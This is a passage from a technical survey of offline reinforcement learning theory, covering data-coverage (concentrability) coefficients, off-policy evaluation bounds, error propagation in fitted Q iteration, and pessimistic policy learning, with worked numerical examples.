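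If the root mean squared Bellman error on the data is again 0.01, the Bellman error must be $0.1\,\phi$ or $-0.1\,\phi$. Under the target policy, errors of $+0.1$ and $-0.1$ occur equally often, so the actual error in the return is zero, while the bound from $C^{\mathrm{sq}}$ is $10\times10\times0.01 = 1$.

The coefficient is zero because every function in this class gives the policy a return of zero. Realizability implies that this return is correct, so there is nothing to learn about it. Adding a constant feature allows other returns and makes the example less degenerate. The mean feature vector becomes $(1,0)$, the bound on $C^{\mathrm{avg}}$ becomes 1, and $C^{\mathrm{sq}}$ stays at 100.

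The table compares the coefficients, with the resulting bound on the error in the return in brackets.

| | Three pairs, indicator features | Different states, same features | One feature that cancels in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio | 20 (0.447) | infinite (none) | 100 (1.0) |
| $C^{\mathrm{sq}}$, linear form | 20 (0.447) | 1 (0.1) | 100 (1.0) |
| $C^{\mathrm{avg}}$, linear form | 5.28 (0.230) | at most 1 (0.1) | 0 (0) |

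The last column assumes that pairs with the same feature value have the same relative frequencies in the data and under the target policy.

### An accurate return from an inaccurate function

A small $C^{\mathrm{avg}}$ guarantees an accurate estimate of $J(\pi)$, but $\hat f$ may still be far from $Q^\pi$ at the state-action pairs the policy visits.

The example with one feature shows how large the gap can be. Suppose $\phi$ keeps its value throughout each trajectory, so a patient who starts at $+1$ stays there. If the Bellman error is $0.1\,\phi$, the telescoping identity gives an error in estimated return of $+1$ for trajectories that start at $+1$ and $-1$ for those that start at $-1$. The function is therefore wrong by 1 at every pair the policy visits, and only the average over both kinds of patients is right.

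This matters if the learner later changes the mix of patients or uses $\hat f$ to compare actions. To bound $\mathbb{E}_\nu[(\hat f-Q^\pi)^2]$ for a distribution $\nu$, Jiang and Xie require the data to cover the occupancy of $\pi$ started from $\nu$, as measured by $C^{\mathrm{sq}}$. In the example this coefficient is 100, which allows errors of size 1, the size that occurs.

### Whether the coefficient can be smaller

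An upper bound leaves open whether a better proof or a better algorithm could do without $C^{\mathrm{avg}}$. For linear classes the answer is largely no. Duan and Wang (2020), in *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation*, define a chi-squared divergence restricted to a function class,

$$\chi^2_{\mathcal{F}}(\nu,\mu) = \sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_\nu[f]\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}_\mu[f^2]} - 1,$$

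which becomes the ordinary chi-squared divergence when $\mathcal{F}$ contains all functions. In the linear case $1+\chi^2_{\mathcal{F}}(d^\pi,\mu)$ is exactly $m^\top\Sigma_\mu^{-1}m$. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $n$ recorded transitions, they show that fitted Q evaluation has an error of order

$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{1+\chi^2_{\mathcal{F}}(\bar d^\pi,\mu)}{n}}$$

plus terms that shrink faster. Here $\bar d^\pi$ is a version of the occupancy that weights each step by the number of steps left. They also prove a lower bound for all estimators that nearly matches. The factor is therefore a property of the problem and not of the proof. The same analysis shows that errors add up over the horizon instead of multiplying, once the number of transitions is of order $DH^3$, up to logarithms and factors that describe how well the data cover the features.

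The coefficient also has a practical advantage over the density ratio, because a learner can estimate it. The mean vector $m$ depends on the unknown occupancy, but under completeness the expected next feature vector is a linear function of the current one, $\mathbb{E}[\phi(x')\mid x] = B\phi(x)$. Regressing next features on current features gives an estimate of the matrix $B$. If $\phi_0$ is the mean feature vector of the first pair, then

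$$m = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t B^t\phi_0.$$

Duan and Wang use such estimates to compute a confidence bound from the data alone. The bound assumes completeness, which the data can't fully confirm.

*A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes $m^\top\Sigma_\mu^{-1}m$ as the tightest known coefficient for estimating returns in the linear setting. A looser alternative averages the length of $\Sigma_\mu^{-1/2}\phi(x)$ over individual pairs instead of averaging the features first. When $d^\pi=\mu$, the square of this alternative can be as large as $D$, whereas $m^\top\Sigma_\mu^{-1}m$ never exceeds 1.

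They analyze an algorithm that solves for the $\theta$ at which the one-step differences have zero average product with every feature. For linear classes this gives the same solution as Bellman residual minimization. The leading term of their bound is

$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

without the factor $\log|\mathcal{F}|$, which for a linear class is of order $D$. The saving is possible because the learner needs an accurate value for only one starting distribution, and so in only one direction of the feature space. It applies only to large samples, as the remaining terms still depend on $D$. When completeness fails, $B$ is only the best linear prediction of the next features, and the coefficient $C$ uses the vector that the formula for $m$ gives with this $B$. That vector can differ from the policy's true mean features.

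Two 2022 papers use the restricted divergence for classes larger than the linear one. *Off-Policy Fitted Q-Evaluation with Differentiable Function Approximators* uses it for functions that are differentiable in their parameters. *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Off-Policy Evaluation on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep Networks* uses it for neural networks and notes that it is often much smaller than the largest density ratio. If the networks are flexible enough to be wrong at one rare state-action pair and right everywhere else, the divergence is only slightly smaller than that ratio.

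### Bellman residual orthogonalization

Zanette and Wainwright (2022), in *Bellman Residual Orthogonalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, arrive at a related coefficient from a different method. The exact Q function has no Bellman error anywhere, so the product of its Bellman error with any test function $\psi(x)$ averages to zero over the data. Their method keeps every candidate $f$ that comes close to this for all $\psi$ in a chosen test class:

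$$\Big|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\psi(x_i)\big(f(x_i)-r_i-\gamma f(s_i',\pi)\big)\Big| \le \sqrt{\frac{\rho}{n}}\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\psi(x_i)^2+\lambda}.$$

The number $\rho$ grows with the logarithm of the sizes of the classes, and $\lambda$ is a small constant of order $\rho/n$ that limits the influence of test functions the data barely cover. The lowest and highest values of $J_f(\pi)$ among the remaining candidates form a confidence interval for the return. Its width is at most of order $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{K^\pi\rho/n}$, where the off-policy cost coefficient is

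$$K^\pi = \max_f\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[b_f]\big)^2}{(1+\lambda)\,\rho/n},$$

with the maximum over the candidates that satisfy the constraints when averages over $\mu$ replace those over the data. The numerator is the same as in $C^{\mathrm{avg}}$. The denominator is the level to which the constraints hold the error, instead of the mean squared Bellman error itself.

The test functions determine the size of $K^\pi$. If the class contains the density ratio $w$, scaled to be at most 1, one of the constraints limits $\mathbb{E}_\mu[w\,b_f]$, the average Bellman error on the target's occupancy. Then $K^\pi$ is at most roughly $\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]$, and completeness is not needed. If the class contains the Bellman errors of all candidates, the constraints keep the mean squared Bellman error small, and $K^\pi$ is at most a constant times $C^{\mathrm{avg}}$.

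A learner who isn't sure which assumption holds can combine the two test classes. More constraints leave fewer candidates, so the coefficient for the combined class is at most the smaller of the two, although $\rho$ increases with the number of test functions. For linear classes, Zanette and Wainwright make the interval easy to compute by using only $D$ test functions, one for each eigenvector of the data's feature matrix. Under completeness the coefficient is then at most of order $D\,m^\top(\Sigma_\mu+\lambda I)^{-1}m$, a bound that is larger than the linear form of $C^{\mathrm{avg}}$ by a factor of $D$.

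## Covering every policy or only one

To estimate the return of one fixed policy, a learner needs data that cover that policy's occupancy. Choosing a policy requires more than this, because the learner chooses after seeing the data and tends to choose policies whose returns it has overestimated.

Suppose a learner computes an estimate $\hat J(\pi)$ for every policy in a class $\Pi$ and returns the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest estimate. For any comparison policy $\pi'$ in the class,

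$$J(\pi')-J(\hat\pi) = \big[J(\pi')-\hat J(\pi')\big] + \big[\hat J(\pi')-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The first bracket is the error for one policy that we can fix in advance. The second is at most zero because $\hat\pi$ has the highest estimate. The third is the overestimate for whichever policy is selected, and error alone can give the highest estimate to a policy that the data hardly cover. The Bellman error on the occupancy of $\pi_f$ plays the same role in the previous section's bound for greedy policies.

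The classical solution is to assume coverage for every policy that the learner might return:

$$C = \max_{\pi\in\Pi}\,\max_{x}\,\frac{d^\pi(x)}{\mu(x)}.$$

If the function class is also Bellman complete for every policy in $\Pi$, Jiang and Xie bound the shortfall $J(\pi')-J(\hat\pi)$ by a constant times $\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{C\log(|\mathcal{F}||\Pi|/\delta)/n}$. The bound depends on the size of $\Pi$ because the estimates must be accurate for all policies at once.

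### How errors move through fitted Q iteration

The early coefficients were more complicated than this $C$ because of how fitted Q iteration and its relatives work. Fitted Q iteration starts from a function $f_0$. In round $k$ it gives each record the target $r+\gamma\max_{a'}f_{k-1}(s',a')$ and fits $f_k$ to these targets by least squares. After $K$ rounds the learner acts greedily with respect to $f_K$. Let $e_k = f_k-\mathcal{T}f_{k-1}$ be the regression error of round $k$, which least squares keeps small on average over $\mu$.

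If every $|e_k|$ were at most $\varepsilon$ at every pair, the contraction argument would be enough. Each round would multiply the old error by $\gamma$ and add at most $\varepsilon$, so the distance from $f_k$ to the optimal Q function $Q^\star$ would settle at or below $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Acting greedily introduces another factor of the effective horizon, and the classical bound on the final loss is $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, or $180\,\varepsilon$ at $\gamma=0.9$.

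For average errors we have to follow each $e_k$ to the places where it matters. The obstacle is the maximum in $\mathcal{T}$, which is not linear. But a maximum over actions is at least the value at any particular action, so we can replace it with a fixed policy on either side. Let $\pi_k$ be the greedy policy for $f_k$, and let $(P_\pi g)(x)$ be the average of $g$ at the next pair when $\pi$ picks the next action. Then, at every pair,

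$$\gamma P_{\pi_{k-1}}(Q^\star-f_{k-1}) - e_k \;\le\; Q^\star-f_k \;\le\; \gamma P_{\pi^\star}(Q^\star-f_{k-1}) - e_k.$$

Applying the right-hand inequality repeatedly averages $e_k$ over the pairs that the best policy reaches $K-k$ steps later. Applying the left-hand inequality repeatedly averages $e_k$ over the pairs reached by following $\pi_{K-1}$ for one step, then $\pi_{K-2}$, and so on down to $\pi_k$. An old error therefore matters at the pairs that this sequence of greedy policies reaches. The learner finds these policies only as the algorithm runs, so the early coefficients take a maximum over all sequences of policies.

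### The coefficient from 2003 to 2019

Munos (2003), in *Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration*, replaced the worst-case norm with quadratic norms, which least squares can control. The algorithm there alternates between estimating the value of the current policy and switching to the greedy policy for that estimate. Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, credit that work with the condition that no transition probability exceeds a constant times $\mu$:

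$$C(\mu) = \max_{s,a,s'}\frac{P(s'\mid s,a)}{\mu(s')}.$$

Here $\mu$ is a distribution over states, as in most of the early work. If $C(\mu)$ is finite, one step under any policy from any starting state leads to a distribution that is at most $C(\mu)$ times $\mu$, and the same bound holds after any number of steps. $C(\mu)$ can be smaller when the transitions are noisier. With $N$ states and uniform $\mu$, a single deterministic transition is enough to make $C(\mu)$ equal to $N$. On a continuous space where $\mu$ has a density, deterministic transitions make $C(\mu)$ infinite.

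Munos (2007), in *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration*, looked at where policies can actually concentrate after several steps. Let the first state come from a distribution $\rho$, and let $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_m$ choose the first $m$ actions in turn. The $m$-step coefficient is

$$c(m) = \max_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_m}\,\max_s\,\frac{\Pr[s_m=s]}{\mu(s)},$$

and two discounted sums combine the steps:

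$$C_1 = (1-\gamma)\sum_{m\ge0}\gamma^m c(m), \qquad C_2 = (1-\gamma)^2\sum_{m\ge1}m\,\gamma^{m-1}c(m).$$

The weights in each sum add up to one, so both are averages of the $c(m)$. The first sum suffices for bounding a policy's loss by the Bellman error of one final function. The second belongs to value iteration, where an error first travels through the remaining rounds and then along the path of the final policy. There are $m$ ways to divide $m$ steps between these two stages, which explains the extra factor $m$. If the error of every round has a $p$-norm of at most $\varepsilon$ under $\mu$, then after many rounds the $p$-norm of the final loss under $\rho$ is at most

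$$\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,C_2^{1/p}\,\varepsilon.$$

A few small problems make the differences clear. Take 1,000 states, uniform $\mu$ and $\rho$, and $\gamma=0.9$.

| | $C(\mu)$ | $C_2$ | Largest $c(m)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every next state equally likely | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every policy permutes the states | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Walk along a line | 1,000 | at most 18.1 | 1,000 (in the limit) |
| One policy sends all states to the same state | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

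In the walk, each action moves one step left or right with probability 0.9 and otherwise does nothing, and the end states are dead ends. A policy that always chooses left adds only 0.9/1,000 to the probability of the left end state at each step. So $c(m)$ is at most $1+0.9m$, and discounting keeps $C_2$ small for a line of any length.

Munos uses this walk to compare the old and new bounds. The reward is 1 at both ends and 0 elsewhere, and the learner fits straight lines to the state values. In the worst-case norm, the best fit in each round has an error of 0.5, however many states there are. With a million states, the least-squares fit has a root mean squared error of about 0.0014. The worst-case bound on the loss is then 90, even though no return exceeds 10, while the bound with $C_2$ is about 1.1.

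Munos and Szepesvári extended the theory to infinite state spaces and finite samples, for a learner with a simulator that can generate transitions from any state. They interpret the finiteness of $C_2$ as a limit on how fast $c(m)$ grows with $m$. The growth can even be exponential, as long as discounting outweighs it. For least squares, their statistical error falls only as $n^{-1/6}$. They attribute this slow rate partly to learning state values, which requires taking a maximum over noisy sample averages.

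Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári, in *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration*, replaced the largest ratio in each $c(m)$ with $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]}$, the root of the second moment. They illustrate the gain on a 1,000-state chain whose only policy drifts to one end, where the largest ratio approaches 1,000 and their coefficient approaches $\sqrt{1000}\approx32$. This comparison exaggerates the gain, because a bound on the mean absolute error that uses the largest ratio also takes its square root. When all the probability is on one state, the two bounds are equal. The second moment helps when extreme ratios are rare. If a policy spends 1% of its time in one state and spreads the rest evenly over the others, the largest ratio is 10 but the second moment is about 1.08, so the factor in the bound falls from 3.2 to 1.04.

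Their analysis also gives more weight to errors in later rounds. The weight of an error is multiplied by $\gamma$ for each round that follows it, so at $\gamma=0.9$ an error made 20 rounds before the last counts about an eighth as much as one in the last round. Farahmand and colleagues suggest using more samples or richer function classes in the later rounds.

*Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (Scherrer, 2014) compares the many existing coefficients across algorithms. The bound for standard approximate policy iteration contains a double sum over all sequences of policies, like $C_2$. Policy Search by Dynamic Programming, which keeps a separate policy for each step, has a bound whose coefficient involves only the best policy and equals the largest ratio of $d^{\pi^\star}$ to $\mu$. But the error term in that bound depends on the true value function of the current policy. A simulator can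 supply this value by running the policy, but a fixed dataset can supply it only if the data cover the policy.

Scherrer distinguishes this coefficient from a discounted sum of per-step ratios for the same policy, which can be much larger. In the previous section's long chain, the ratio of $d^\pi$ to $\mu$ is 1, but the ratio at step $m$ is $1/((1-\gamma)\gamma^m)$. Every term in the discounted sum therefore equals 1, and the sum is infinite for an infinite chain.

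Chen and Jiang gave the definition its simplest form. They call a distribution over state-action pairs admissible if some policy, possibly one that changes from step to step, produces it at some step. They then assume that no admissible distribution exceeds $C$ times $\mu$ at any pair. Apart from the change from states to pairs, this is the last column of the table, so the simplification gives up the benefit of discounting. For fitted Q iteration with a Bellman-complete class and many rounds, the learned policy comes within $\varepsilon V_{\max}$ of the best return with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

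$$n \;\gtrsim\; \frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4}.$$

The error now falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. With a million functions, $\delta=0.01$, $C=20$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formula gives about 370 million records if the hidden constant is one. Much of this number comes from the fourth power of the effective horizon. For Bellman residual minimization, the greedy-policy inequality from the previous section involves only the second power and gives about 15 million records in the same example.

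### A tree that no dataset can cover

Chen and Jiang show that in some environments $C$ is large for every dataset. Their example is a tree of depth $H$ with $|\mathcal{A}|$ branches at each node. Transitions are deterministic, so each of the $|\mathcal{A}|^H$ leaves has a policy that reaches it with certainty.

Ten successive binary choices give 1,024 leaves. Each leaf has its own final state-action pair, which some policy visits with probability 1 at step ten. The probabilities of these pairs under $\mu$ sum to at most 1, so at least one is no larger than 1/1,024. The ratio for the policy that visits that pair is therefore at least 1,024, whatever $\mu$ is. If a single $\mu$ must also cover the 1,022 pairs at earlier steps, the largest ratio is at least 2,046. With twenty choices, the largest ratio exceeds a million.

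This shows only that the upper bound is large. To show that the problem itself is hard, Chen and Jiang give every leaf a reward of 1 with probability ½, except for one unknown leaf where the probability is $½+\varepsilon$. Finding that leaf is the same as finding the best of $|\mathcal{A}|^H$ slot machines, which takes on the order of $|\mathcal{A}|^H\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ samples even if the learner chooses each trial based on earlier results. Such a learner knows the transitions, so it could collect data from any $\mu$ and run any batch algorithm on them. Therefore no combination of sampling distribution and batch algorithm can do better. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\delta=0.01$ and two actions, the formula gives about 470,000 samples when $H=10$ and 480 million when $H=20$.

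The hardness comes entirely from the number of different places that policies can reach, not from the function class. The learner may use the class of all Q functions possible in this family of trees, together with a second class that contains all their one-step updates. Realizability and completeness then both hold, and the logarithm of the first class's size is only $H\log|\mathcal{A}|$, or about 6.9 for ten binary choices.

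### Environments with few hidden states

A large state space does not always have this problem. Suppose a robot moves around a grid and sees a camera image at each step. The robot could see an enormous number of images, but each one depends only on the robot's cell and on random variation in light and noise. Chen and Jiang show that for such environments there is always a $\mu$ with $C\le|\mathcal{Z}|\,|\mathcal{A}|$, where $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of hidden states. With 25 cells and four moves, $C$ is at most 100 for this $\mu$, however many images are possible.

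The distribution is easy to construct. For each hidden state $z$, find the policy and the step that make $z$ most likely, and call that probability $p(z)$. Let $q(s\mid z)$ be the probability of image $s$ in hidden state $z$. No policy at any step can visit the pair $(s,a)$ with probability greater than $\sum_z p(z)\,q(s\mid z)$. Now collect data by choosing one of the $|\mathcal{Z}|$ policies at random, running it to its step and then taking a uniformly random action. This visits $(s,a)$ with probability at least

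$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{Z}|\,|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_z p(z)\,q(s\mid z),$$

and dividing one expression by the other gives the bound. The images cancel because every policy that reaches a cell sees the same distribution of images there.

A similar result holds for low-rank transitions, where $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is an inner product of $D$ features of $(s,a)$ and $D$ features of $s'$. According to Jiang and Xie, some sampling distribution then achieves $C\le D\,|\mathcal{A}|$. These results concern the best possible $\mu$, which is the topic of the next section, on coverability. A hospital's records were not designed to cover every policy, so their $C$ may be huge or infinite even when a better dataset could exist.

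### One rarely sampled bad action

For a fixed dataset, then, it would help to require coverage of only a good policy. A bandit problem, which has one state and no later consequences, shows why this should be possible and why the methods so far don't achieve it.

Suppose a learner has 10,000 records and picks the action with the highest observed success rate. A good action succeeds 70% of the time and appears in 9,998 records, and a bad action succeeds 30% of the time and appears in two. The learner chooses the bad action if both of its records are successes, which happens 9% of the time. If there are 50 such bad actions with two records each, the good action still has 9,900 records, but the chance that at least one bad action has two successes, and that the learner therefore chooses a bad action, is 99%.

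The all-policy coefficient is 5,000 in both versions, because the policy that always takes a given bad action puts probability 1 on a pair with probability 0.0002 in the data. For the good action, the ratio is at most 1.01. Taking the maximum over policies means that the learner must estimate the value of every bad action accurately, although it only needs to establish that the good action has a high value and avoid rating a bad action above it.

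The remedy is to rank actions by a lower confidence bound instead of an estimate. Let $R(a)$ be the mean reward of action $a$, and let $R^-(a)$ and $R^+(a)$ be the ends of an interval around it that the learner computes from the data. Assume that all the intervals contain the true means, and let $\hat a$ be the action with the highest $R^-$. For any comparison action $a'$,

$$\begin{aligned} R(a')-R(\hat a) &\le R(a')-R^-(\hat a) && \text{because } R^-(\hat a)\le R(\hat a)\\ &\le R(a')-R^-(a') && \text{because } \hat a \text{ maximizes } R^-\\ &\le R^+(a')-R^-(a') && \text{because } R(a')\le R^+(a'). \end{aligned}$$

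The widths of the intervals for $\hat a$ and all the other actions have dropped out, leaving only the uncertainty about $a'$. Judging each action by the lowest value the data allow is called pessimism.

In the version with 51 actions, standard confidence intervals that all hold simultaneously with 99% probability are about ±0.022 for the good action and about ±1.5 for each bad one. The bad actions' lower bounds are all negative, so the learner picks the good action. The argument bounds the shortfall at 0.043.

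Pessimism can also work on the tree if the data come from a competent policy. Suppose half of the recorded trajectories reach the best of the 1,024 leaves. The ratio for the best policy is then 2 at every step, and about 20,000 trajectories are enough to guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.05, however the other half are distributed. This is consistent with the lower bound, which applies to learners that must choose $\mu$ without knowing where the best leaf is.

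A disadvantage of the rule is that a pessimistic learner would ignore a rarely tried action even if it actually succeeded 95% of the time. Such an action would commonly succeed in both of its two trials, but with 50 candidates, so would some of the bad ones. A learner that could collect more data would have reason to try these actions, so exploration methods often rank actions by the upper bound instead.

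### Pessimism with value functions

The same three-line argument applies to policies. If $J^-(\pi)$ is a valid lower bound on the return of every policy $\pi$ in $\Pi$, then the policy that maximizes $J^-$ has a return at most $J(\pi')-J^-(\pi')$ below that of any $\pi'$ in $\Pi$. The problem is to compute such a bound.

One could subtract the previous section's error bound from the estimated return. That bound contains the policy's own density ratio. In a bandit, the ratio is one over the action's frequency in the data, but in a longer problem it depends on $d^\pi$, which is unknown.

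Jiang and Xie describe a way around this that never computes a ratio. For each policy $\pi$, keep every function whose estimated mean squared Bellman error is at most a threshold $\epsilon_0$:

$$\mathcal{F}^\pi = \{f\in\mathcal{F}:\ \hat{\mathcal{E}}(f;\pi)\le\epsilon_0\}, \qquad J^-(\pi) = \min_{f\in\mathcal{F}^\pi}J_f(\pi).$$

The set $\mathcal{F}^\pi$, called a version space, contains the candidates that the data can't rule out. The estimate $\hat{\mathcal{E}}$ subtracts the variance of the target by fitting a second function, as described earlier. The threshold is of order $V_{\max}^2\log(|\mathcal{F}||\Pi|/\delta)/n$, which is large enough to keep the true $Q^\pi$ in the set for every policy. So $J^-(\pi)$ is a valid lower bound on $J(\pi)$.

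It remains to show that the bound is tight for $\pi'$. When the class is complete for $\pi'$, every function in $\mathcal{F}^{\pi'}$ has a true mean squared Bellman error of at most $2\epsilon_0$ under $\mu$. By the telescoping identity and the largest-ratio inequality, its estimated return is then within $\sqrt{2C_{\pi'}\epsilon_0}/(1-\gamma)$ of $J(\pi')$, where $C_{\pi'}$ is the largest ratio of $d^{\pi'}$ to $\mu$. Substituting the threshold gives the version-space guarantee:

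$$J(\pi')-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\frac{\sqrt{C_{\pi'}}\;V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Pi|+\log|\mathcal{F}|+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

This bound uses single-policy concentrability where the bound at the start of this section used the maximum over all policies. We can also replace single-policy concentrability with $C^{\mathrm{avg}}$ for $\pi'$, so for linear classes the data need to cover only the mean feature vector of $\pi'$.

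In the sepsis example, the records are compatible both with functions that predict survival for very sick, untreated patients and with functions that predict death. An ordinary fit picks one of these functions more or less arbitrarily. A pessimistic learner scores a policy by the lowest return that any compatible function predicts, so minimal treatment scores poorly unless the function class connects these patients to other data that rule out the functions predicting death.

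The guarantee holds for all $\pi'$ in the class simultaneously, so it is useful even when the data don't cover the best policy. If the data come from the logging policy's occupancy and $\Pi$ contains that policy, the logging policy's ratio is 1. With enough data, the learned policy is therefore not much worse than the logging policy, if the function-class assumptions hold. This guarantee would not hold if treated and untreated patients differed in ways the data don't record.

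### The clipped coefficient

Even for a single policy, the largest ratio can be high when the data are good. Suppose there are $S=1{,}000$ states, and the best policy spends half its time in one of them. Suppose also that this state, paired with the right action, makes up 1% of 100,000 records. The ratio is 50, but the learner has 1,000 records there, enough to estimate one number well.

For problems with a finite number of states, the clipped coefficient corrects this by capping the occupancy at $1/S$:

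$$C_{\mathrm{clip}} = \max_{s,a}\frac{\min\{d^{\pi^\star}(s,a),\,1/S\}}{\mu(s,a)}.$$

The ratio at the busy state falls from 50 to 0.1. If the policy splits the other half of its time evenly among the remaining 999 states, and the rest of the data cover those states evenly with the right actions, the clipped ratio there is about 0.5, which is the maximum. The clipped coefficient can therefore be less than 1, unlike an ordinary concentrability coefficient.

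To see why capping is harmless, suppose that the best policy is deterministic and that the learner's uncertainty at a state is $\sigma/\sqrt{n\mu(s)}$. Here $\mu(s)$ is the probability of the state with the best action, and $d(s)$ is the state's probability under the best policy. A pessimistic bound contains the average uncertainty over $d$. By the definition of the clipped coefficient, $1/\mu(s)\le C_{\mathrm{clip}}\,(1/d(s)+S)$ wherever $d(s)>0$, so

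$$\sum_s d(s)\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n\mu(s)}} \le \sigma\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{clip}}}{n}}\sum_s\Big(\sqrt{d(s)}+d(s)\sqrt S\Big) \le 2\sigma\sqrt{\frac{S\,C_{\mathrm{clip}}}{n}}.$$

The last step uses $\sum_s\sqrt{d(s)} \le \sqrt S$. The same calculation with the ordinary coefficient gives $\sigma\sqrt{SC/n}$. In the example, the average uncertainty is $0.07\,\sigma$, the clipped bound is $0.14\,\sigma$, and the ordinary bound is $0.71\,\sigma$.

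The cap requires a finite number of states. With continuous states, $1/S$ is zero and the definition is meaningless. That case would need a coefficient that depends on the function class instead.

### Faster rates with a KL penalty

All the bounds so far on a learned policy's loss shrink like $1/\sqrt n$. If the learner's objective includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, the loss can shrink like $1/n$, and this still requires coverage of only one policy. The argument is short for a bandit.

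Let $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the reference policy and $\beta>0$ the strength of the penalty. The learner wants to maximize

$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The best policy, $\pi_\beta$, has probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$. The learner only has an estimate $\hat r = r+g$ and uses the policy that is best for $\hat r$. For $t$ between 0 and 1, let $\pi_t$ be the best policy for the reward $r+tg$, so that $\pi_0=\pi_\beta$ and $\pi_1$ is the learned policy. Differentiating $G(\pi_t)$ gives $-t\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_t}(g)/\beta$, and integrating gives an exact formula for the loss:

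$$G(\pi_\beta)-G(\pi_1) = \frac1\beta\int_0^1 t\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_t}(g)\,dt.$$

The loss is quadratic in the error because the penalty makes the action probabilities change smoothly with the error, and a small change near a smooth maximum lowers the objective very little. Without the penalty, a tiny error can switch the learner from one action to another.

The variance is still under $\pi_t$, which depends on the learned reward. This is where pessimism helps. If $\hat r$ is a lower confidence bound, then $g\le0$ for every action, and $g^2$ is largest where $g$ is lowest. Increasing $t$ moves probability toward actions with higher $g$, so it can only decrease $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[g^2]$. The average at $t=0$ is therefore the largest, and

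$$G(\pi_\beta)-G(\pi_1) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g^2]}{2\beta} \le \frac{C_{\pi_\beta}}{2\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[g^2],$$

where $C_{\pi_\beta}$ is the largest ratio of $\pi_\beta$ to $\mu$. With finitely many actions, the squared confidence widths average to order $1/n$ under $\mu$, up to logarithms, so the loss is also of order $1/n$. For example, if $\beta=0.1$, the ratio is 2 and the mean squared error is 0.0001, this bound is 0.001. The corresponding bound without a penalty is $\sqrt{2\times0.0001}\approx0.014$.

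The improvement applies to the penalized objective. Measured by reward alone, the learned policy can fall short of a comparison policy $\pi'$ by an additional $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. To bring that term below $\varepsilon$, the learner must reduce $\beta$ in proportion to $\varepsilon$, and the number of records then grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$ again. The fast rate is most useful when staying near the reference policy is part of the goal. The calculation also holds state by state when actions don't affect later states, as in the simplest models of language-model fine-tuning, which a later section covers.

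### The cost of pessimism

The version-space guarantee mostly concerns what the data allow. Computing $\hat\pi$ as defined would require solving a constrained minimization for every policy in $\Pi$. The guarantee also requires $\mathcal{F}$ to contain $Q^\pi$ for every policy in $\Pi$, even those that the data don't cover, since otherwise $J^-(\pi)$ might exceed the true return. It requires completeness only for $\pi'$.

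Jiang and Xie present two algorithms that are easier to run. Pessimistic soft policy iteration starts from a uniformly random policy $\pi_1$. In round $k$ it finds the function $f_k$ in the version space of $\pi_k$ that gives the lowest return, and then updates

$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_k(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta f_k(s,a)},$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The final policy picks one of the $K$ rounds at random at the start of each trajectory and uses that round's policy throughout.

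The performance-difference lemma explains the design by splitting the shortfall of $\pi_k$ into three terms. The first is the Bellman error on the occupancy of $\pi_k$, which contributes at most zero because $f_k$ underestimates the return of $\pi_k$. The second is the Bellman error on the occupancy of $\pi'$, which is small if the data cover $\pi'$. The third compares the actions of $\pi'$ with those of $\pi_k$ under $f_k$. The learner can't act greedily on $f_k$ because it computes $f_k$ only after fixing $\pi_k$. But the exponential update, a standard method for making decisions when payoffs change, brings the average of the third term down to order $\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\log|\mathcal{A}|/K}$.

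That can take many rounds. With 25 actions and $\gamma=0.9$, reducing the term to a tenth of $V_{\max}$ takes about 32,000 rounds if the constant is one. The learner has to store every round's value function to compute the current policy. With linear functions it can store the sum of the parameter vectors instead, but with neural networks it can't. The algorithm also requires completeness for all the policies it might produce, which is a stronger assumption than the one in the version-space guarantee.

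Finding the lowest function in the version space is a convex problem for linear classes. For neural networks, it is a nested optimization problem, which is hard to tune. Practical versions replace it with ordinary step-by-step value updates. Jiang and Xie point out that this breaks the guarantee because, in a finite-horizon problem, the updates fix the values of later steps before the pessimism at the first step can influence them.

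Pessimistic value iteration avoids the inner problem. It runs fitted Q iteration but subtracts an uncertainty term $b_k(s,a)$ from the fitted function at every pair in every round. If the true update always lies within $b_k$ of the fit, the resulting functions never exceed the true values of the policies they define. The shortfall from $\pi'$ is then at most twice the discounted sum of $b_k$ along the path of $\pi'$. For linear regression with features $\phi$, the uncertainty term is a multiple of

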